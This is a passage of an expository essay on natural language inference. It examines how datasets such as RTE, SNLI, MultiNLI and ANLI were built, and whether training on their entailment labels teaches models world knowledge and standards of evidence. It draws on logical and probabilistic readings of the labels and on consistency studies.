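# What training on natural language inference teaches language models: world knowledge, standards of evidence and shortcuts

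## The task, its labels and the argument from accuracy to knowledge

Natural language inference (NLI) is a task in which a person or a program reads two sentences and decides how the second stands in the light of the first. The first sentence, the premise, serves as evidence. The second, the hypothesis, gets one of three labels: entailment if the premise establishes it, contradiction if the premise rules it out, neutral if the premise does neither. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2000s to compare how well programs handle meaning, at first under the name recognising textual entailment (RTE). Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, notes that most people now use the two names interchangeably, though critics object that "entailment" has a stricter sense in linguistics. His survey gives this example:

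| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog | A woman is on the phone | entailment |
| (same) | A woman is walking her dog | neutral |
| (same) | A woman is sleeping | contradiction |

Recognizing the entailment takes little beyond English, but the other two labels require more. A reader who picks contradiction for the sleeping woman relies on the fact that people do not hold phone conversations in their sleep, which the premise does not mention. A reader who picks neutral for the dog walk has noticed that the woman may well own the dog and may have stopped halfway round the park, and has decided that a likely hypothesis is not certain enough to count as entailed.

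A label seems to depend on both world knowledge and an evidential standard. World knowledge consists of facts and regularities that follow neither from the premise nor from word meaning and grammar alone. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) divides it into common knowledge, which people state outright (canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals), and commonsense knowledge, which they seldom state because everybody has it. For example, someone who sees a six-foot person carrying a two-foot person, and hears that they are father and son, knows which is which without asking. An evidential standard is a rule for how much support, and what kind, a conclusion needs.

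### How people built the datasets

The first RTE challenge took place in 2005. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) defines a text as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, and explicitly assumes "common background knowledge". For instance, a reader may conclude from a sentence about a politician's visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory that Peugeot makes cars. Annotators gathered pairs of texts and hypotheses from seven applications, including question answering and machine translation, and labelled each pair True or False. A second judge also labelled each pair. The organisers discarded the pairs on which the two disagreed, a fifth of the total, and some others that looked controversial. This left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing. Most systems scored between 50 and 60% on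 the test, where answering True every time scores 50%.

A few hundred sentence pairs are far too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions told them to use only the caption "and what you know about the world". Because the workers wrote each sentence to fit a given label, the wording contains traces of the label, called annotation artefacts. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's, became the "gold" label. About 98% of these pairs had a majority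 label, and 58% were unanimous.

Photo captions cover a narrow range of subjects, such as people, dogs, beaches and sport. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. The result, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can score a system separately on "matched" pairs, from genres it trained on, and "mismatched" pairs, from genres it did not. Williams and her co-authors observed that the hypotheses "can rely heavily on knowledge about the world".

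By 2019 trained models scored so well on both corpora that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had writers compose examples to fool the models. Each writer received a passage and a target label, then wrote hypotheses until the current model got one wrong or the permitted tries ran out. Other people then checked that the writer's label was right. The team ran three rounds, training a stronger model for each. The resulting dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), has 162,865 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs. Every test pair fooled a model, and human checkers confirmed its label.

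### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

An NLI classifier takes a pair of sentences and outputs three probabilities, one per label. Training on labelled pairs adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the recorded labels more probable.

In 2015 a network had to learn everything above the level of single words from the labelled pairs. The best network that Bowman and colleagues trained condensed the premise and hypothesis separately, each into a list of 100 numbers, then fed both lists through three small layers to the output. The layers that did this started with random weights. The word vectors beneath them, lists of numbers standing for single words, had been pretrained on 840 billion tokens of text, and training on SNLI adjusted them too. Their other strong system, a linear classifier that counted words, word pairs and overlaps between the two sentences, learned only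 from SNLI.

Later work pretrained the whole network rather than just the word vectors. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, without NLI labels. They selected 15% of the word pieces, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the original pieces from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence had followed another in the source. They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it again, much more briefly, on a labelled task. For NLI, the input is a single sequence containing a special marker, the premise, a separator and the hypothesis. The network's final state at the front marker is a vector C of H numbers. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, a matrix W with a row for each of the three labels, and computes the label probabilities as softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax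 turns any three scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, and training reduces it by adjusting W and all the pretrained parameters.

For the larger BERT model, H is 1,024, so the new layer has 3,072 weights. The other 340 million or so come from pretraining. SNLI's training pairs average 22 words each and total about 12 million words, less than 0.5% of the text BERT had already processed.

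### Held-out accuracy

Developers test a classifier on pairs held out of training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the classifier's most probable label matches the recorded one. With three equally common labels, guessing scores about 33%. Memorizing the training pairs alone would not help, because the test pairs are new. But the test pairs still resemble the training pairs, because the same kind of writer made both from the same kind of text, following the same instructions.

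In 2015 the word-counting classifier reached 78.2% on SNLI's test set and the neural network 77.6%. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B, an open model with no fine-tuning for the task, scored 89.3% on MultiNLI's matched development set in November 2026. MultiNLI is harder than SNLI, so the gap between these numbers understates the progress. On MultiNLI, the best of the three networks Williams and colleagues tried in 2017 scored about 72%, and BERT reached 86.7% a year later.

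Models may have little left to gain on MultiNLI, where individual annotators agreed with the gold label 88.7% of the time. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 predictions counted as errors for the largest Llama 3.1 model and found that every one depended on an ambiguity over which people could reasonably differ. ANLI is harder. OLMo 3 32B scores 61.6% on it, and Qwen3.8-27B, a similar open model, scores 75.2%.

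### The argument in four premises

People who build NLI datasets have long hoped that training on them would teach something general. Bowman and colleagues wrote that such training "can provide rich domain-general semantic representations". They reasoned that a network must accurately represent the scenes that the sentences describe to succeed at the task. This argument has four premises when it is extended from sentence meaning to knowledge and evidence.

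1. The labels record a relation that nobody can judge without world knowledge and an evidential standard.
2. Trained models predict the labels well on new items.
3. They could not do so by a cheaper route.
4. What they use, they learned from the NLI training.

Therefore NLI training teaches models world knowledge and standards of evidence.

Psychologists who design tests would recognise the first three premises as a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces one account of validity to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. On that account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation. The fourth premise is a causal claim that goes beyond validity,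 and no test score taken after training can settle it.

All four can fail, as an invented item shows. The premise is "Rosa left the milk on the counter all through the July heatwave", the hypothesis is "The milk has gone sour", and the recorded label is entailment. Someone who chose that label used the fact that milk sours within days in the warmth. They also used a standard that tolerates a small doubt, since an unopened carton of long-life milk would not have soured.

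Premise 1 fails if the label does not depend on those things. If the guidelines had counted only what follows from the meanings of the words, the right label would have been neutral, and a labeller who had never heard of milk going off could have chosen it. The part of the premise about evidence can also fail on its own. If three labellers accept near-certainty and two require proof, the majority label is entailment, but it combines votes cast under two standards, so a model that matches it has matched neither standard exactly.

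Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "new" covers. A model might label the item about Rosa's milk correctly but mislabel one about a catch of fish left on a quay in the same heat, because the second item came from another corpus with different phrasing. Such drops in accuracy are common. The 2015 network that scored 77.6% on SNLI scored 46.7% on SICK, an older set of sentence pairs with the same three labels, and its makers suspected that this was partly due to small differences in how the task was presented to annotators. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored 92.6% on SNLI and 31.1% on ANLI after fine-tuning on SNLI and MultiNLI, though ANLI's makers chose test pairs that such models had got wrong, which exaggerates the drop. More of the same data doesn't obviously help. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) compared fine-tuning on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000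 examples and found that the larger sets raised accuracy on similar data without making the model more robust on data from other sources. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuned models are reasonably accurate within their own domain but well short of human accuracy outside it.

The argument depends most on its third premise, because judging a relation and predicting a label are different tasks. A model can predict the label from anything in the pair that correlates with it. It could have learned that "milk" in the premise and "sour" in the hypothesis usually mean entailment. It would then be right about Rosa, but it would give the same answer if she had put the milk straight into the fridge an hour ago. Models do learn rules like this. When Bowman and colleagues trained their word-counting classifier on only 100 examples, one of its most heavily weighted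 features linked "playing" in the premise to "outside" in the hypothesis, which works because most of the photographed scenes are outdoors. Simple rules also had limits. In 2015, both leading systems answered neutral when the premise described a racing driver leaping from a burning car and the hypothesis said he was escaping danger, a pair that requires knowing what fire does to people. Yet the same systems got more than three-quarters of the test set right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score alone neither confirms nor refutes understanding.

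Finally, even if the model does use the fact about milk, premise 4 fails if it learned that fact before NLI training. Cookery pages and novels mention sour milk often enough that the model could have learned it in pretraining. The NLI data may then have taught the model little more than what the three labels mean and when to use them. The 89.3% for a model without NLI fine-tuning suggests this, as does a result from Madaan and colleagues. Pretrained models did poorly on most NLI sets when given only the question, did much better with one worked example in the prompt, and improved little beyond about ten examples. Ten examples can show a model what the question is, but they cannot contain all the facts about fire, dairy products and dog-walking that thousands of test items require.

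Such models may have seen the benchmarks in their pretraining text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for MultiNLI in a public corpus close to the one behind OLMo 3 and found passages from 21% of the premises, which come from published sources anyway, but from only 1 to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Verbatim copies of whole items were therefore rare in that corpus, although the search would have missed paraphrases. Fine-tuning may still add something when a model receives it, but a good score can no longer be credited to NLI training by default, as it largely could for the word-counting classifier of 2015.

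### Needing, having and having been taught

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating the claims that the task requires X, that the model has X, and that the training taught the model X. For example, a driving test requires eyesight and the people who pass it can see, but they didn't learn to see from driving lessons.

The three claims need different evidence. The first, that the task needs knowledge of milk, is about the labels and the people who chose them. It can be tested without training a model, by rewriting the item so that the fact no longer matters, or giving it to readers who lack the fact, and seeing whether the label changes. The second, that a model has the knowledge, needs experiments on that model, such as changing the item so that the milk is in the fridge. The third needs at least a comparison of the same model before and after NLI training, and preferably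 also a comparison with a copy that had an equal amount of some other training. Premise 1 states the first claim. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to lead from the first claim to the second, and premise 4 from the second to the third.

A pretrained model may also have a great deal of knowledge that no NLI item draws on, and training may teach it a habit that the task doesn't require, such as treating scenes as outdoors by default.

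X in the conclusion covers both world knowledge and a standard of evidence, and the conclusion may hold for one but not the other. A model could learn that milk sours in the heat from any number of texts. How sure one must be that the milk has soured before writing "entailment" is partly a convention of the people who made the dataset, and a model is much more likely to learn that from the labelled pairs.

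## Which relation between sentences the labels record

In logic, one sentence entails another if every possible situation that makes the first true also makes the second true. By this definition, "Two dogs are running" entails "Two animals are running". The sentence about Rosa's milk doesn't entail that the milk has gone sour, because it is logically possible for milk to keep for ever.

The people who built the RTE datasets wanted a looser relation. The US standards institute NIST took over the challenges in 2008, and its *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) gives the definition that had become standard, which is that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical person reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Annotators for the first challenge already followed a guideline to mark very probable inferences True. One text in that challenge mentions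 a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers conceded in PASCAL's proceedings that he could in theory have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but they kept the label True.

The RTE definition replaces certainty with likelihood, and a relation between two sentences with a fact about what people infer. If a text describes a rectangular plot of 391 square metres whose sides are each a whole number of metres greater than one, the shorter side must be 17 metres, but few readers would infer that. Someone who reads that the street is wet, however, may well infer that it has rained, though a burst pipe would also explain it. Strictly speaking, a model trained on RTE labels learns to predict what readers conclude, including any mistakes that most readers share.

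SNLI's wording sounds stricter. Bowman and colleagues gave their writers an example of each label for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the photo, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, because the dogs can't run and sit at once. MultiNLI's instructions likewise describe an entailed hypothesis as "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true. Taken literally, "definitely" would make the cardinal's death in 1993 a neutral item. But SNLI's writers could use what they knew about the world, and their instructions don't specify how certain that knowledge must be to support a "definitely".

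Some researchers have tried to separate the strict cases from the loose ones after the pairs were labelled. Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* divides pairs labelled TRUE into Entailed and Implied. A pair is Entailed if no "reasonable world" makes the text true and the hypothesis false, and Implied otherwise. Hypotheses taken from a quotation were usually classed as Implied, since a person can say something false. The definition of Entailed depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which excludes worlds in which milk never sours.

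### What the premise has to contribute

If readers can use background knowledge to judge whether a text entails a hypothesis (H), that knowledge may be enough to entail it without the text. NIST's organisers excluded such cases with a rule: "Text and knowledge entail H, but knowledge alone cannot entail H".

Their guidelines give two examples about melting ice. In the first, the text "Global warming causes permafrost's shrinking", from an article about the Arctic, entails "Ice is melting in the Arctic". The reader has to know that permafrost is frozen ground and that it shrinks when the ice in it melts, but the text states that it is shrinking. In the second, the text quotes a man who calls "the problem" man-made and warns of worse damage, and the hypothesis is "The ice is melting in the Antarctic". To understand the quotation, a reader must already know from the context that the problem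 is melting Antarctic ice. The quotation adds no evidence for the hypothesis, so the label is "no entailment", even though the hypothesis is true.

In a third example, the text reports that the trial of the novelist Orhan Pamuk "is expected to start on December 16", and the hypothesis is that he went to court that day. Another article in the same collection confirms that he did. The label is still no entailment, because annotators had to rely on general knowledge about trials, and trial dates often change.

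The rule concerns how the hypothesis is inferred from the text. An annotator in 2011 probably already knew that Arctic ice was melting, but the permafrost pair still counts as entailment because the hypothesis can be inferred from the text without assuming it. The label doesn't record how an answer was reached, so a model that answers yes because the claim about Arctic ice is common in its training data gets the same score as one that infers the claim from the text about permafrost. SNLI's instructions don't include this rule, although the request for an alternate caption does discourage general truths like "Dogs are animals".

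### Four kinds of inference under one label

When the first challenge took place, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, three linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center, complained in *Local Textual Inference* (2005) that nobody had defined which inferences should count. They distinguished three kinds that depend on language and a fourth, less clearly defined kind that depends on generally available knowledge. The examples in this table are theirs, except that the last combines two of them.

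| Kind of inference | Text | What a reader infers | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Bill murdered John | Bill killed John | Murder is a kind of killing |
| Conventional implicature | Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right | Bush was right | "Realize" commits the writer to what comes after it, even in a negative sentence |
| Conversational implicature | Some soldiers were killed | Not all soldiers were killed | A cooperative writer who knew that all had died would have written "all" |
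| World knowledge | Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad | Tony Hall arrived in Iraq | Baghdad is in Iraq |

Small changes of wording can change what follows from a sentence. If "Bill didn't murder John" is true, Bill may still have killed him, so a program can't draw inferences just by replacing specific words with general ones. The writer of "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" is committed to Ames's success, but changing the opening to "According to the press" removes that commitment. A writer can also cancel a conversational implicature without contradiction, for example by implying that not all the soldiers are dead and then adding that in fact they all may be. Zaenen and her co-authors would still count such implicatures as inferences when the text is a single sentence that doesn't cancel them.

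Only the bottom row of the table needs world knowledge, meaning facts beyond the premise, word meaning and grammar. The line isn't sharp, since nobody can say whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday is knowledge of English or of the world, but many pairs fall clearly on one side. For example, a model could correctly label every pair that depends on murder being a kind of killing without knowing anything about Iraq. The claim that nobody can judge the labels without world knowledge is therefore true of some pairs and false of others with the same label.

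Zaenen and colleagues also went through PASCAL's development pairs and found that annotators used background knowledge unevenly. One text mentions "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease", and annotators accepted that it entails "Bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for the 'mad cow disease'". But they rejected the inference from a text about Nirvana's "Teen Spirit" to the hypothesis that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. Together, these decisions assume, for no obvious reason, that a reader knows the long name of a cattle disease but not the full title of a famous song. The BSE item is also hard to reconcile with NIST's rule, since a reader who knows the long name well enough could judge the hypothesis without the text.

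The critics considered other items plain errors. Annotators marked "Hippos do come into conflict with people quite often" as entailing "Hippopotamus attacks human", though not every conflict is an attack. They also accepted a kidnapping as fact when the text reports only that a statement, said to be from al Qaida, claimed it. A few items chosen by critics can't establish an error rate. The critics also thought the challenge was meant to test language apart from world knowledge, whereas PASCAL's definition explicitly assumes background knowledge. Still, the examples show that annotators who shared a definition differed over what a reader may assume beyond the text.

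### Why both sentences must describe one scene

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but otherwise both can easily be true. Labellers could always assume a shared event or never assume one, but Bowman and colleagues saw that neither rule works for sentences in general. Without the assumption, almost nothing counts as a contradiction except a clash with a universal claim. If labellers always make it, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event can't be both.

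The same problem arises for entailment when sentences mention people and places. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

SNLI deals with this by making both sentences captions of one photo. A writer who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume that this dog is the most prominent thing in the picture and very likely the only dog, so any caption in which the dog does something incompatible is false. Annotators seem to have found the convention natural. For example, all five annotators of one pair labelled "A man is driving down a lonely road" a contradiction of "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", though both sentences could be true of different events. Agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect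 agreement.

A model that predicts SNLI's contradictions must therefore have learned this convention about captions, or something with the same effect. The convention doesn't hold for newspaper articles, where two sentences often concern two different boats. It is neither a fact about dogs and racing cars nor a standard for how much evidence is enough.

### Three readings of the labels in logic

In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ask what logical relation a model could learn from SNLI's labels. They compare three readings, writing a for the premise and b for the hypothesis. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then". The box □ means "in every situation under consideration", and the diamond ◇ means "in at least one". The final formula is slightly shorter than theirs but equivalent to it.

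| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Strict conditional with a possible premise | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | □¬a ∨ (◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b)) |

Suppose a pair of sentences is an entailment when a → b is true, a contradiction when a → ¬b is true, and neutral when both formulas are false, where the arrow is the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic. The first formula is false only when a is true and b is false, and the second only when a and b are both true. Both can't be false at once, so no pair can be neutral, yet neutral pairs make up a third of SNLI. When a is false, both formulas are true, so the pair is both an entailment and a contradiction. Blanck and colleagues nevertheless found two earlier papers that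 define the labels this way.

The strict conditional avoids the problem because it covers many situations. A pair is neutral if a and b are both true in some situation, and a is true and b is false in another. For example, two dogs running through a field may be chasing a stick in one situation and a rabbit in another.

World knowledge enters through the choice of situations. Blanck and colleagues suggest considering only situations that are similar enough to the real world, but they don't specify how similar. Rosa's item is neutral if the situations include kitchens where an unopened carton of long-life milk stays good on the counter through July, and an entailment if they don't. How much evidence a label requires therefore depends on which situations someone picks, which the formulas don't determine.

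NIST's rule about knowledge can be written in the same notation. If we consider only situations that agree with common knowledge, □(a → b) means that the text and common knowledge together entail the hypothesis, and ◇¬b means that common knowledge alone doesn't entail it. Blanck and colleagues mention that the guidelines for the fifth RTE challenge required hypotheses to be possibly false, and count this as another notion of entailment.

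A caption of a real photo describes something that can happen, so for the possible-premise reading, Blanck and colleagues add the condition that the premise is possible (◇a) to both entailment and contradiction. The two strict readings therefore give different labels only when the premise is impossible. On the plain strict reading, an impossible premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, because no situation makes the premise true and so none can be a counterexample. On the possible-premise reading, such a pair is neutral.

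The readings therefore differ when the two sentences are swapped. On the plain strict reading, a contradicts b when no situation makes both true. The order of the sentences doesn't matter, so if a contradicts b, then b contradicts a. This principle can fail on the possible-premise reading, where b contradicts a only if b is also possible (◇b), which the original pair doesn't guarantee. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis is "Two dogs are flying a helicopter". No situation like the real world contains dogs that fly helicopters, so the premise contradicts the hypothesis. After the swap, the plain strict reading still yields a contradiction (and, oddly, an entailment as well), but the possible-premise reading yields neutral.

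The possible-premise reading does guarantee the weaker result that the swapped pair is never an entailment. If b entailed a, b would be true in some situation and a would be true there too, but the original contradiction rules out any situation in which both are true.

### What happened when the pairs were reversed

Blanck and colleagues tested these consequences on a version of RoBERTa. They trained it on SNLI after replacing 75,000 of the training pairs with pairs that a distilled DeepSeek-R1 language model had written. They then reversed 3,023 contradiction pairs that the trained model had labelled correctly. It answered contradiction for 79.5% of the reversed pairs, as the plain strict reading predicts, neutral for 20.1% and entailment for 0.4%. The possible-premise reading predicts that the answer will not be entailment, which was right for 99.6% of the pairs. They tentatively conclude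 that the possible-premise reading fits the model better.

That comparison was uneven because the prediction "not entailment" accepts either neutral or contradiction as an answer. Any answer that satisfies the stricter prediction, "contradiction", therefore satisfies it too, so the 99.6% for "not entailment" could not have been lower than the 79.5% for "contradiction".

The neutral answers are more informative, and they support the possible-premise reading less than they seem to. On that reading, a reversed contradiction is neutral only if the original hypothesis was impossible in itself, like the dogs in the helicopter. Blanck and colleagues read 50 of the reversed pairs that the model answered neutral, and the oddities they list don't include impossible hypotheses. In 25 of the 50, the original hypothesis referred back to the premise with a phrase such as "The man" (anaphora). Seven pairs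 could pass as neutral in both directions, three contained an explicit "not" and one was a command. In a comparison group of 50 pairs that the model answered contradiction both ways, only eight contained anaphora.

An SNLI pair that all five annotators labelled contradiction shows how this can happen. The premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". In that order, both sentences seem to be about the same man. If the order is reversed, "A man inspects the uniform" seems to introduce a different man. The reader then has little reason to assume a single scene, so neutral becomes a sensible answer. The formulas can't represent this because they treat a sentence as making the same claim in either position, an assumption that Blanck and colleagues themselves point out.

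The size of the effect also depends on the generated training data. The model answered contradiction for 76.2% of all 3,237 reversed contradictions, including those whose originals it had got wrong. A second copy, trained with 75,000 pairs from Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, did so for 83.7%. The two models differed only in the source of about a seventh of their training pairs, so neither figure can be attributed to SNLI's labels alone.

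Blanck and colleagues found that when a hypothesis from one pair was reused as the hypothesis of a new pair, the model tended to give it the same label as before. They took two hypotheses, b and c, written for the same caption, where the caption contradicted c, and used b as the premise and c as the hypothesis. When the caption neither entailed nor contradicted b, the most that follows is that b doesn't entail c, but the model labelled 84.3% of these pairs contradictions. When the caption entailed b, the figure was 82.1%, so b's relation to the caption made little difference. Perhaps c contradicted any description of the scene, as its writer had intended. It is also quite possible that the model relied on the wording of c alone, since a copy trained without premises still scored about 70 on SNLI.

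The premise did affect the model's answers in other tests. When the caption entailed b, and b entailed a generated sentence c, the model labelled the caption and c an entailment 96.8% of the time. When the caption neither entailed nor contradicted b, that fell to 59.0%. The two figures would have been about equal if the model had only repeated c's earlier label. Its answers fit fairly closely with a coherent relation between sentences other than the material conditional. It is much less clear which of the two strict readings that relation resembles, and Blanck and colleagues agree that they can't yet fully separate the two.

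People don't always follow the formulas either. Two of the authors labelled 100 generated or recombined pairs without knowing the expected answers, and for nine pairs they settled on a label that the generating prompt or the logic had excluded. In one pair, the premise describes a man and a woman jumping in the water, and the hypothesis is "They are completely dry". Chaining two correct labels gave contradiction, but both annotators chose neutral, presumably because the man and woman could still be in mid-air and dry.

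### Accuracy without consistency

A hypothesis usually makes several claims, and its label limits which labels those claims can have. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, used this to check whether a model's labels are consistent with each other. They had a language model break 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into atoms, single facts that the hypothesis entails. One premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and its hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The atoms include "There are two people", which the premise entails, and "There are two people who are men", which it contradicts.

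Srikanth and Rudinger counted a model's answers as consistent if they obeyed these rules:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every atom.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one atom.
- If the pair is neutral, at least one atom is neutral and the premise contradicts none of them.

The test covered six models from 2023 and 2024, each given 12 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning for the task. Each model's results count only the atoms that it classified as following from the hypothesis. All figures are percentages.

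| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency when the label was right | Consistency when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

Between 10 and 20% of the models' correct labels were inconsistent with the labels they gave to the atoms, or parts, of the hypothesis. The most accurate model, GPT-4o mini, was not the most consistent. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the model has judged the parts of the hypothesis correctly. When Srikanth and Rudinger derived the overall label from a model's own atom labels, accuracy fell for every model, including GPT-4o mini, which dropped from 89.8 to 81.3%.

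Some of the inconsistency comes from the test, because atoms can be stilted sentences that hardly ever occur in SNLI, such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich". In one case, GPT-4o correctly answered neutral because a man cycling down a paved trail might or might not be on a sidewalk. It then answered that "The man is riding on the sidewalk" does not entail "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk". That removed the only atom in doubt and made its answers inconsistent. This is a real mistake, but it was in interpreting an awkward sentence rather than in judging where the man was riding.

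The rules are also a little too strict. If the premise is "Only one of Anna and Ben has finished the race" and the hypothesis is "Anna and Ben have finished the race", the premise contradicts the whole hypothesis but neither of its atoms. Such cases are probably rare among photo captions. A more common problem may be that the rules work better when entailment is certain than when it is only likely. Five independent atoms that are each 95% likely are all true only 77% of the time, so a careful reader could accept every atom as entailed and still call the whole hypothesis neutral.

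These models had no NLI fine-tuning, so we can't learn from their lapses what such training teaches. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) ran a similar test on four small classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points when each label was derived from the atoms. But Huang's method splits hypotheses much more coarsely, and it left 89% of them as a single fact, with almost no room for inconsistency. If the whole loss came from the other 11%, the classifier that fell from 92.4 to 91.7% lost about seven points on those hypotheses.

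Huang then trained models on single facts instead of whole hypotheses. When he added up the probabilities that a small version of DeBERTa, another successor of BERT, gave for the separate facts, its accuracy on hypotheses with three facts rose from 76.5 to 86.6%. Training on SNLI's ordinary labels had apparently left the model worse at judging single facts than it could have been. But only 149 hypotheses had three facts, and on the 25 with four, the model trained on single facts scored lower, 72% against 88%.

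## How much support, and of what kind, the labels require

The RTE definition leaves open how likely a hypothesis must be to count as "most likely true". The question is easier to state with probabilities. Write p for the premise, h for the hypothesis and K for what the reader already knows. P(h | K) is the probability of the hypothesis before the reader sees the premise, and P(h | p, K) is its probability afterwards. An evidential standard for entailment can then have two parts:

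- Threshold: P(h | p, K) is at least t, a high number such as 0.95.
- Relevance: P(h | p, K) is higher than P(h | K), so the premise has made the hypothesis more likely.

A pair is a contradiction when "not h" meets both conditions, and neutral when neither h nor "not h" does.

The relevance condition comes from *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment* (Glickman, Dagan and Koppel, 2005). Learning that John was born in France makes it much more likely that he speaks French, but doesn't prove it. Glickman and his co-authors proposed that a text probabilistically entails a hypothesis whenever it raises the probability that the hypothesis is true. Their definition doesn't require that probability to reach any particular level, and they use the probability given the text only as a measure of confidence. But they did set a threshold, though not a numerical one, when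 they told the two judges who labelled their test pairs to answer "true" only if they could infer the hypothesis "with high confidence".

The two-part standard is a reconstruction, since the guidelines for RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI contain no such inequalities. Glickman and colleagues also didn't base their prior probability on what a reader knows. They allowed "Paris is the capital of France" a prior below 1, though most readers are certain of it. NIST's rule that knowledge alone must not entail the hypothesis resembles the relevance condition but is stricter. If a reader already considers a hypothesis 96% likely and the premise raises that to 99%, the premise is relevant, but with t at 0.95 NIST's rule would exclude the pair because the reader's knowledge alone passes the threshold.

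The two conditions can conflict. Suppose one adult in ten buys a lottery ticket, each ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning the jackpot, and the premise is "Rosa bought a ticket".

| Hypothesis | Probability before the premise | Probability after it | Threshold of 0.95 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa won the jackpot | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | fails | passes |
| Rosa did not win the jackpot | 0.99999999 | 0.9999999 | passes | fails |

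Buying a lottery ticket makes Rosa ten times as likely to win the jackpot. If relevance were enough for entailment, "Rosa bought a ticket" would therefore entail "Rosa won the jackpot". If passing the probability threshold were enough, the same premise would entail "Rosa didn't win", even though buying a ticket is very slight evidence that she did. The two-part standard requires both, so both pairs are neutral, and most labellers would probably agree.

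When Glickman and colleagues explain the relevance condition, they expect the probability of the hypothesis to be "significantly higher" after reading the premise, but their formula accepts any increase, even from 96.0 to 96.1%. No premise can raise the probability of something already certain, so under this condition nothing entails "All dogs are dogs", although in logic every sentence entails it.

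In practice, relevance seldom decides a label. If a hypothesis starts below the threshold, any premise that lifts it to the threshold must raise its probability, so relevance matters only for hypotheses that a reader would have accepted without the premise. SNLI probably has few of these, since its hypotheses are captions of particular photos. A model could therefore ignore relevance and lose little accuracy on SNLI, so it can learn little about relevance from SNLI's labels.

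### Whether the labels share one threshold

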